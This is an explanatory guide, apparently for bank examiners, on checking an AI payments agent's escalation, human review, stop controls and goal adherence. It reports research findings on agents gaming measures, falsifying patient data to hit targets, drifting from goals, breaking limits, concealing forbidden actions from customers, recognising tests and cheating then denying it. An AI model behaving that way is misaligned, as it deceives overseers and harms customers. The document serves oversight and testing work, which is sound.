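Limits that apply no matter who has signed in are more dependable. The bank can cap how much a customer sends to new payees in a day and ask for confirmation on the customer's phone, although an agent that can read the customer's messages might be able to confirm the payment itself. A generalist examiner can test both controls in an afternoon. These controls also matter for the payments agent, because its queue may include transfers that an outside agent started, which the account history will show as the customer's own.

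## Checking escalation, human review and the stop control

Permissions that allow a good release also allow a bad one of the same size, so the bank also relies on people. When it says that "people oversee the agent", it is making three claims: the agent escalates the right cases, reviewers examine them properly, and the bank can stop the agent when something goes wrong. An examiner has to check each claim separately, because any of them can be false while the other two are true.

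### Looking for missed cases

Sampling escalated cases is the easiest way to check escalation, because the bank already has them in a queue, but it misses any case the agent failed to escalate.

Suppose that in the quarter under examination the filter holds 100,000 payments. The agent escalates 2,000 of them and decides the other 98,000. Compliance staff reread all 2,000 and conclude that 1,800 needed a person to decide them. The bank reports that the agent's escalations are 90% accurate. That figure covers only the payments the agent escalated, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerable customers the agent missed among the other 98,000.

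To look for missed cases, the examiner asks for a random sample of 300 of the 98,000 cases and finds that three should have gone to a person. That is 1%, which implies about 980 missed cases in the quarter.

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Decided by the agent | about 980 | about 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | about 2,780 | about 97,220 | 100,000 |

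The agent therefore caught about 65% of the cases that needed a person (1,800 / 2,780). This estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which would mean the agent caught between 39% and 90% of the cases that needed a person. If the bank persuades the examiner that one of the three did not need a person, the estimate rises from 65% to 73%.

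A sample of 3,000 with 30 missed cases would narrow the range to between 56% and 73%. But at five minutes a case, reading it would take 250 hours instead of 25. An examiner with a few weeks on site could have the bank's staff read the larger sample, then personally reread some of it.

A single rate for all escalations can also hide the worst failures. Suppose 1,600 of the 1,800 correct escalations were sanctions flags, and a full list of flagged payments shows that the agent missed none. All 980 missed cases then involve vulnerable customers, and the agent caught only 200 of about 1,180, or 17%. The bank's overall rate would mostly reflect how well the agent handles sanctions flags, which it only has to read from a database entry.

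The people who read the sample need more information than the agent had, including staff notes, complaints and call recordings. The log for the $3,900 payment did not mention the son's phone call, so a reader with only the log would have agreed with the release. Mixing in some escalated cases and hiding the agent's decisions also helps keep those decisions from influencing the readers.

The examiner can find misses faster by looking at fraud claims and complaints, but can't apply the miss rate found there to all cases. If 30 of 100 fraud victims should have reached a reviewer, that doesn't mean 30% of the 98,000 should have. A generalist who knows payments can do all of this work without a machine-learning specialist.

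### How often agents ask for help

Researchers measure agents' requests for help in much the same way. Precision is the share of requests that were needed, which is 90% for the payments agent. Recall is the share of needed requests that the agent made, which is about 65%.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential facts in each. An agent could recover a fact only by asking a relevant question of another language model playing a colleague. With all the facts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%. Its recall on those tasks, meaning the share of the altered facts it recovered by asking, was 61%, while that of OpenAI's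 GPT-5.3-Codex was 14%. On the programming tasks, no model's recall exceeded 37%.

Those results date from April 2026, and newer models do far better. In December, the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed GPT-5.4 at about 10, GPT-6 Astra at 65, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 and Muse Wonder 1.0 in first place at 80. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three tries. A payments agent gets only one try with a live payment, so its failure rate could be higher than these scores suggest. It could also be lower, because a benchmark task counts as a failure if the agent misses even one of several facts.

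Whether an agent asks for help depends on the whole system, not just the model, so an examiner should not rely on a vendor's score, even a current one. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions of several coding agents and gave them an extra tool for asking questions. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Some instructions that helped one agent made another worse. If the payments bank rewords its agent's instructions, its earlier evidence on escalation may no longer apply, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

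The benchmark also suggests how to design test cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because most of the gaps only became apparent during the work. A bank testing escalation can make the test harder by putting a sign such as "the customer seems confused" in an old staff note that the agent has to fetch, instead of in the payment message.

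An agent's output sometimes contains a doubt that the agent doesn't act on. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, examined more than 3,600 failed runs. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. If the payments bank stores the model's text, staff can search cases that ended in a release for phrases such as "unclear" or "cannot confirm". Finding none proves little, because the GPT models in the study tended to proceed confidently on wrong assumptions.

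The benchmark combines precision and recall into one score that weights them equally. That suits a programmer who doesn't want to be asked many questions, but it doesn't suit a bank. An agent with 65% precision and 90% recall would get the same combined score as the payments agent, but it would miss far fewer customers while wasting more of the reviewers' time.

### What review records can show

Suppose the payments agent attaches a recommendation to each case it escalates, and a reviewer accepts or overrides it. A generalist examiner can read four measures from the bank's records.

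| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: share of recommendations that reviewers accept | 99% | The recommendations are nearly always right |
| Time per case | Half of the cases take under 40 seconds, though the file takes four minutes to read | Reviewers read the file before they open the case |
| Overrides: who makes them, and what happens next | One reviewer makes 18 of the 20 overrides | That reviewer gets the hardest cases |
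| Workload: cases per reviewer per hour | Decisions speed up when the queue is long | The bank sends simple cases to reviewers in batches |

The approval rate is more informative when the examiner knows how often the agent is wrong. Suppose independent staff recheck a sample of the agent's recommendations and find that 8% were wrong, but reviewers had overridden only 1%. Even if every override was correct, reviewers caught only one error in eight.

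Without such a recheck, the records are ambiguous. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, notes that if a record contains only accept and reject decisions, nobody can tell a considered approval from a rubber stamp. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs validation, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can all weaken it. Bank examiners could reasonably take the same view, since they would not accept a sanctions filter merely because the bank had switched it on.

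### Experiments on people who oversee agents

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of judging it independently. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about workers missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. Recent experiments support this worry.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. On two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that a case looked fine is therefore weak evidence that it was.

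Time spent was a better guide to whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that gap is probably time spent fixing the defect after finding it. Keyboard activity would have been misleading, because successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A bank that measures its reviewers' attention by clicks may therefore be rewarding the wrong behaviour.

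Skill in the subject also mattered. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest the payments bank should choose reviewers for their knowledge of fraud rather than of AI.

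Alertness may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. It is still worrying for a reviewer whose last bad recommendation was 50 cases ago. Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. Everyone saw their results, so the improvement could be due to practice, feedback or both.

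A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, they missed small but important errors. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If the payments bank says its reviewers like their new dashboard, the examiner should ask whether they catch more errors with it.

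*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, a weakness these experiments share. A fraud specialist who reviews payments every day might do better than a laboratory volunteer, or might do worse out of boredom, and the bank has to test its own reviewers to find out.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that checking outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to supervise agents during their work. Such supervision is hard to apply to an agent that decides more than three cases a minute. The payments bank could have a person approve only the riskiest steps, such as the first payment to a new payee, but those reviewers would be open to the same bias.

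Some regulators doubt that a human in the loop is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. An accountable manager has a reason to fix poor reviewing, which a tired reviewer may not have, but the manager first has to know that the reviewing is poor.

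### Planting cases among real ones

A planted case has a known right answer, so it can show whether reviewers would catch an error. A test at the payments bank could run like this:

1. Fraud specialists outside the review team write 80 cases. In 40 of them, the agent's recommendation is wrong, for example because it recommends releasing a payment from a customer whose notes describe pressure from a stranger.
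2. A second specialist answers all 80 without seeing the recommendations. The bank drops or rewrites any case on which the specialists disagree.
3. Staff attach the cases to test accounts, so that an approval can't move real money.
4. Over several weeks, the bank feeds them into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are.
5. The examiner compares the reviewers' decisions with the right answers.

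Without the 40 cases with correct recommendations, a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Spreading the cases out also matters because, if every second case contained an error, reviewers would soon become suspicious, and the test would measure how they perform when they are more alert than in ordinary work.

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 83%, so the test is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to distinguish a good team from a very good one. Reviewer errors also add to escalation failures. If the agent escalates 65% of the cases that need a person and reviewers handle 70% of those correctly, only about 45% of the cases that need a person are handled correctly.

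The bank can also test whether the agent's recommendations contribute to reviewers missing bad payments. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, had each participant do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. The payments bank could remove the recommendation from half of the planted cases. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad payments without the recommendation and 70% with it, they would do better to form their own view before seeing the recommendation.

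An examination may be too short for such a test, but a bank can run one every quarter and keep the results. A generalist examiner can then read a few of the planted cases to see whether they were too easy, and check when the reviewers learned of them. The bank should use the scores to improve training and staffing. If it disciplines people for each miss, reviewers will have a reason to warn one another about the planted cases.

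### What a survey of bankers asked about shutdown

Bank examiners already ask about "kill switches" and who has the authority to intervene, according to the Reuters story in The Daily Record. The survey behind the American Banker headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* does not support the conclusion that most banks would have poor answers to these questions.

The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), which surveyed 230 American banking professionals in April. It asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and respondents chose one of four areas. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, for a total of 72%. The other options were customer remediation and preparedness for attacks.

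The survey did not ask whether a bank could shut its AI down. A bank with a good stop control would count towards the 34% if its arrangements in the other areas were even better, while a bank with no stop control would be left out if it considered its reporting even worse. The respondents were individuals, and the report doesn't say how many banks they came from. The publisher's press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), misleadingly described 34% of respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

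The survey shows that many bankers consider stopping AI a relative weakness, which is a good reason to test it. Automation bias was the most common answer, at 34%, when respondents were asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to AI safety. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks, so it gains if they feel unprepared.

### Timing a stop

A stop control suspends an agent and its permissions. Under the OCC framework, banks may test suspension and recovery for their more consequential agents, according to Morrison Foerster. The most direct test is a timed drill.

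Timing should start when the fault begins, not when somebody orders the stop, so that it includes the time people take to notice the fault. Staff can measure this by feeding the monitoring system a simulated run of bad releases without warning the people who watch it. The table gives invented results for the payments agent, which can release up to $4 million an hour.

| Stage | Time | Most the agent could release |
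|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fault | 6 minutes | $400,000 |
| The duty manager orders the stop | 4 minutes | $267,000 |
| Staff withdraw the agent's permissions | 2 minutes | $133,000 |
| Requests already in the queue finish | 3 minutes | $200,000 |
| Total | 15 minutes | $1 million |

The bank could truthfully report that it stopped the agent in two minutes, but less than a seventh of the possible loss would occur during that time. A drill on a Tuesday morning, with everybody at their desks, would give too favourable a result, because a fault on a Friday night might go unnoticed for hours.

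In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program that made millions of mistaken trades and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, cited the case to American Banker as an example of runaway automation. He said most firms using AI have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so nobody would know when to use the stop control. Meghji was more worried about a system that makes slightly wrong decisions for months. The 980 missed escalations are a failure of this kind and would not set off an alarm.

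**Who may order the stop.** An article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a named person must already have the authority to order a stop when an incident begins, because committees tend to stall when speed matters most. The examiner can pick a night from the rota and ask the person on duty then what would make them stop the agent, whether they need anyone's approval, and what happens if they can't be reached. If only the vendor can suspend the system, someone should call the vendor's emergency number during the drill.

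**An examiner can check whether the stop also removes the agent's permissions.** The agent's credentials need to be disabled as well as its program closed, because a helper that it started might continue, and some systems issue temporary access passes that remain valid until they expire. After the stop, staff should try to release $9,000 in the test environment with the agent's credentials and then with a helper's. Both attempts should fail. If the agent shares an account with an older program, disabling the account will stop that program too, and staff who know this may hesitate to do it. A generalist can watch these attempts, but a specialist may be needed to find all the credentials that must be withdrawn.

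A stop can leave actions half finished. For example, a payment might have left the bank just before the stop, while the agent's record still shows it as pending. When the agent restarts, it could send the money again. The examiner should ask for a list of every case that was open at the moment of the stop, and check after the restart that the bank has released each one exactly once, refused it or returned it to the queue.

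While the agent is stopped, people would have to decide its 1,500 or so daily cases. At five minutes each, that would take 125 hours a day, or about 18 reviewers. With six reviewers, the bank could decide about 500 cases a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,000 a day. Some of the delayed payments would be wages or house purchases.

Meghji warns that taking an AI system offline while it is processing payments, with nothing to replace it, is itself an incident. He recommends graduated controls that slow the system down, restrict it, and add human review before stopping it completely. The payments bank could lower the agent's limit to $1,000, or have reviewers handle all payments to new payees while the agent continues with the rest. A drill should test these smaller measures as well as the full stop.

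Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." A test copy of the agent may lack the shared accounts and long queues that make a real stop difficult, but stopping the live agent for a drill delays customers. A reasonable compromise is to rehearse in the test environment first, then stop the live agent briefly at a quiet hour with extra reviewers on duty.

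The examiner can then ask how long the bank could manage without the agent. If the answer is half a day, the duty manager has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before ordering a stop, and each minute of waiting could cost up to $67,000.

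## How far goal adherence can be checked

A stop control helps only after somebody notices that the agent is going wrong. Banks would rather show in advance that the agent keeps to its assigned goal, but goal adherence is the hardest of the agent's properties to check. The permission layer can't enforce it, and no database lists the cases in which the agent departed from its goal.

### Three claims in one sentence

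A bank that says "the agent keeps to its goal" is making three claims, and the usual examination evidence supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What an examiner can use | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did its assigned task in the cases examined | A sample of decisions, reread by people who know payments | A long way, within the margin of error that the sample size allows |
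| It will do so in new situations | Tests with unfamiliar cases | Partly, for situations that resemble the tests |
| It is not pursuing something else | Signs of another goal in the log | Hardly at all, because a log without such signs proves little |

Suppose an examiner commissions a review of 300 of the payments agent's decisions, and all of them are right. This result is equally consistent with an agent that works to settle held payments correctly, one that copies whatever human reviewers approved in the past, and one that keeps the queue short as long as nobody objects. These agents would behave differently only in situations missing from the sample, such as a kind of fraud that no reviewer has seen. Reviewing 3,000 ordinary cases would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't show which kind of agent the bank has. Specialists can search a model for hidden objectives, but they need technical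 access to it.

Wrong decisions don't reveal the agent's goal either. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four AI models through 3,120 conversations in a simulated retail bank. One rule let customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The agents handled only about two-thirds of those cases correctly, mostly because they miscounted the days. An examiner who saw an agent accept late withdrawals might conclude that it was putting customer satisfaction above the rules. The bank might then rewrite the agent's instructions instead of giving it the date calculator it needed.

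An agent can miss its goal in several ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| Way of failing | Example at the payments bank |
|---|---|
| Badly specified target | The bank tells the agent to close cases within ten minutes, so it refuses payments that would take longer to check. |
| Drift over a long task | After 300 routine releases in one session, the agent releases a payment that it would have escalated that morning. |
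| Gaming the measure | The bank counts a case as checked if the account-history tool ran. The agent runs the tool and ignores the result. |
| Conflict between goal and limits | The bank wants the queue empty by 5 p.m. and requires the agent to read staff notes before every release. At 4:55 it skips the notes. |

An agent given a badly specified target does what the bank told it to do, so it would pass any test of whether it follows instructions. The remedy is to change the target. The other failures depend more on the model and the software around it, and researchers have measured all three.

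### Drift over long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in a simulated investment firm. They told agents built on four models either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News stories and emails then pushed each agent towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, without ordering it to change. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share it invested that way under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

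When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. The drift seemed to come mainly from agents repeating the pattern of their earlier actions. It was mostly much lower when meaningless text of the same length replaced those actions.

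Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the experiments. In one version, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the holdings that conflicted with it.

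A bank could create the same situation by accident. If the vendor replaces the payments agent's model but the system keeps its memory of earlier cases, the new model will read the old model's mistakes as examples of how to do the job.

Agents can also lose track of a limit that nobody has withdrawn. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Many messages later, the user asks the agent to continue, and it deletes emails without approval. Across 103 scenarios in which nobody tried to trick the agent, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the limit in 12.4% of runs when the limit appeared only far back in a long history. The figure was 1.0% when the latest request restated the limit.

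An agent's risk of breaking a limit at least once grows with the number of cases it handles, as it does with repeated injection attempts. Shen and colleagues prove that this holds even if the cases aren't independent. If the risk never fell below 0.1% per case, the chance of at least one violation over 3,000 cases would be at least 95%. The payments agent decides that many cases in about two working days.

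Some systems shorten a long history by having a model summarise it, and the summary can leave out the bank's rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a spending limit. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after a summary they broke the rules in 30% of runs. Summarising increased violations far more for rules specific to one organisation than for general safety norms, such as protecting personal data, which models tend to follow without being told. The payments bank's rule about vulnerable customers might be closer to an organisation-specific rule. In another test with three models, summarising caused no increase in violations if the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software preserved.

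A generalist examiner can turn these findings into questions for the bank's engineers:

- How many cases can the agent handle before its history starts afresh?
- Does the software summarise the history, and does it keep the rules word for word?
- What remains in the agent's memory when the vendor replaces the model?

Staff can also give the agent 50 test cases at the start of a session and 50 similar ones after 300 routine cases. If it escalates 45 of the early cases but only 30 of the late ones, the bank should shorten the sessions. The payments agent is much less likely to drift if it starts every case with an empty history.

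Drift is harder to recognise in live work because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. There is also no accepted test for it, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes telling drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem. If the payments agent starts refusing more payments after a data breach at a large retailer, it may be adapting sensibly or drifting towards excessive caution. The bank can make this easier to judge by writing down in advance which changes in behaviour it would accept.

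### Gaming the measure

An agent games a measure when it scores well without doing the work the score should reflect. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that training rewards can lead a model to unintended solutions that score well.

The most current comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It measures the average share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and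 finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are 8 of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large for chance to explain, but the exact ranking is less certain than it looks, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

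An examiner can use the tracker to decide which agents to look at first. If the payments agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the bank should be able to explain why it chose that model and what it did to prevent cheating. The exact version matters because models from the same developer can score very differently. The scores don't predict how often an agent will cheat at a bank, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of the bank's payments. A score of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that an agent making 100,000 decisions a quarter will cheat 800 times.

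As with escalation, the software around the model also affects the results. Huyut tested four models, each with five versions of this software. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. It ranked first of the four models in one of these two versions and last in the other.

Models cheat more often when a task is harder to do honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A bank that tests its agent only on easy cases may miss this cheating. Staff could make the payments agent's cases harder by having the account-history tool time out or by including two contradictory staff notes.

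*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also reports that simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The payments bank could make a similar change by counting the cases in which an independent reader agrees with the decision, instead of counting tool calls.

Agents that share their work can learn shortcuts from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If the payments bank runs several copies of its agent with a shared memory, marking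 a bad decision as wrong may not stop the copies from repeating it. Staff should remove the decision from the memory and keep a copy in the action log for examiners.

### When the goal conflicts with the limits

Sometimes an agent can reach its target only by breaking a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such scenarios, four of them in finance. In a medical scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that those patients qualified too.

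Nine of the 12 models broke a constraint in at least a quarter of their runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none of its 80 runs and Grok 4.20 in 49 of 78. Each scenario had one version with an order to reach the target and another that only described the target as important. GPT-5.5 broke constraints in 17.5% of runs with the order and 25% without it. A bank therefore can't rule out this kind of pressure by showing that nobody told the agent to reach a target. Li and colleagues caution that their rates don't estimate how often such incidents happen in real use.

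The wording of a rule can matter as much as the target. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the requirement was worded plainly and no penalty was mentioned, ten of the models always followed the rule. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash followed it only 34% of the time, apparently because it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

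An examiner can look for the same problem in the payments agent's instructions. "Read the staff notes before every release" is a clear limit, but adding "because missed notes cost the bank an average of $12 per case" could lead the agent to weigh $12 against the benefit of finishing early.

### Agents that recognise a test

A planted case is useful only if the agent treats it like a live one. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025, cited in *EvalDetectBench*, 2026) describes the difficulty in its title. An agent might recognise a payments test from an account called "Test Customer 14", a round amount and a staff note with unusually obvious signs of distress.

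*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the internal signals of six models differ between test prompts and prompts typical of ordinary use. A simple classifier trained on each model's signals to separate the two kinds of prompt scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore carry some information about whether a prompt looks like a test, though this doesn't show that they act on it.

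Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites both "Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety" and "Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour". Both claims could be true of different models or tests, so an examiner can't assume that the effect is either large or negligible for a particular agent.

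A test result could be badly misleading even if the agent recognises only some of the planted cases as tests. Suppose the payments agent recognises 70% of them and escalates all of those, but escalates only 17% of the rest, the same share of vulnerable customers that it caught in live work. The test would show that it escalates about 75% of vulnerable customers (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.17), more than four times the live rate. A large gap between the test and live rates is a warning, although the planted cases may simply have been easier.

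Live logs largely avoid the problem because they record what the agent did when nobody was testing it. They are therefore the best evidence about past cases. The bank can also replay a live case, and if the instructions, history and tool results are exactly the same, the model cannot tell the replay from the original. Staff can run such a case 20 times and see how often the agent gets it right. If the agent asks for something it didn't request the first time, staff have to supply a new tool result, and a careless one could reveal that the case is a test.

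Staff can also change a single fact in a live case. For example, they can take a payment that the agent correctly released and add a note about a worried relative. The altered case keeps the untidy details of real work. Okamoto and colleagues similarly placed their purchasing agent in a realistic workplace chat to make the tests less recognisable.

An examiner cannot tell from live logs or replays what the agent would do in a situation that has never occurred, or whether it behaves well only because it treats every case as a possible test. Such an agent might behave well for years and then stop when a new model or new instructions made live work look less like a test.

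### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the payments bank stores this text, an examiner might find a passage such as "The son's call is a concern, but this case has been open for nine minutes and the target is ten." A generalist could see at once why that passage matters, but it is harder to know what to conclude when the reasoning looks fine.

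There is fairly good evidence that models often write about a violation as they commit it. Okamoto and colleagues found that the written reasoning mentioned the relevant rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. The share that didn't mention it ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant overall. A bank that picks the most compliant model may therefore get one whose rare violations are harder to find. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a research institute's overview, reports that agents sometimes mention in their reasoning an instruction not to cheat and then ignore it.

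These figures measure whether the text mentions a rule or gives a reason, not whether that reason caused the action. The model that rewrote the 25 patients' results had written that the results "might be data entry errors", although nothing in the records suggested this. A reader who saw only that explanation might have accepted it. An examiner should therefore check each factual statement in the reasoning against the records.

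An agent's description of its own goal is no more dependable, so interviewing the agent is a poor way to examine it. In the 2025 drift experiments, the goals that models stated at the end mostly matched how they had behaved, but the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested often identified the right goal and still failed to follow it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

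Messages to customers can be false too. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action. Someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, but the tool calls in the action log showed that the agent had taken the action.

Written reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. A passage about gaming a target is strong evidence of a fault, but pages of sensible reasoning are only weak evidence that there is none. Nobody can read all the reasoning from 100,000 cases a quarter, but another AI model can search it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, built such a tool and used it to find cheating in its own evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute also used an automated monitor and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. The payments bank could have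 staff read every case that its monitor flags and a random sample of the rest, as for missed escalations.

An examiner can usefully search the agent's text for signs that it recognises a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) scores models' text for such signs and counts even a hedged remark like "this might be a test". If the payments agent makes such remarks in 30% of planted cases and almost never in live ones, the bank should redesign the planted cases. If the agent never makes them, it may still recognise the planted cases without saying so.

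### What a generalist can check instead

A generalist can't verify an agent's goal directly but can look for signs that it is working towards something else. The most useful first step is to compare the written goal with the measure the bank uses to judge the agent. Suppose the policy requires the payments agent to settle held payments correctly, but the monthly report tracks the share of cases closed within ten minutes. Escalated cases stay open for hours, so every escalation lowers that share.

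The measure can influence an agent that has no access to it. If engineers try five versions of the instructions and keep the one with the best score, they may gradually and unintentionally select for an agent that avoids escalation. The examiner can ask which measure the bank used the last time it chose between versions, and whether the rejected versions escalated vulnerable customers' cases more often.

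Results that are better than the method could produce also deserve attention. Suppose the account-history tool fails in 5% of cases and takes an hour to recover, yet the agent closes 99% of all cases within ten minutes. Of 100,000 cases, about 5,000 should have had to wait for the tool, but only 1,000 took longer than ten minutes. The agent must have closed roughly 4,000 cases without the history. There may be a good explanation, such as a backup source, which the examiner can check by requesting those cases.

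This sort of shortcut can go unnoticed when the decision is correct. Huyut cites a customer-service benchmark, CXBench, in which 80% of the runs that reached the right outcome had not followed the required process. The payments agent could release a payment without checking the history and be right, because most held payments are genuine, but the same shortcut could also release one that isn't.

An examiner should also read the longest and most unusual runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. A random sample of 300 cases would probably contain few or no such runs. Staff can sort the payments agent's log by the number of tool calls and give the examiner the 20 longest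 cases, along with 20 in which the agent used its tools in an unusual order. These cases are a good place to look for faults, though the examiner can't use them to estimate how common a fault is.

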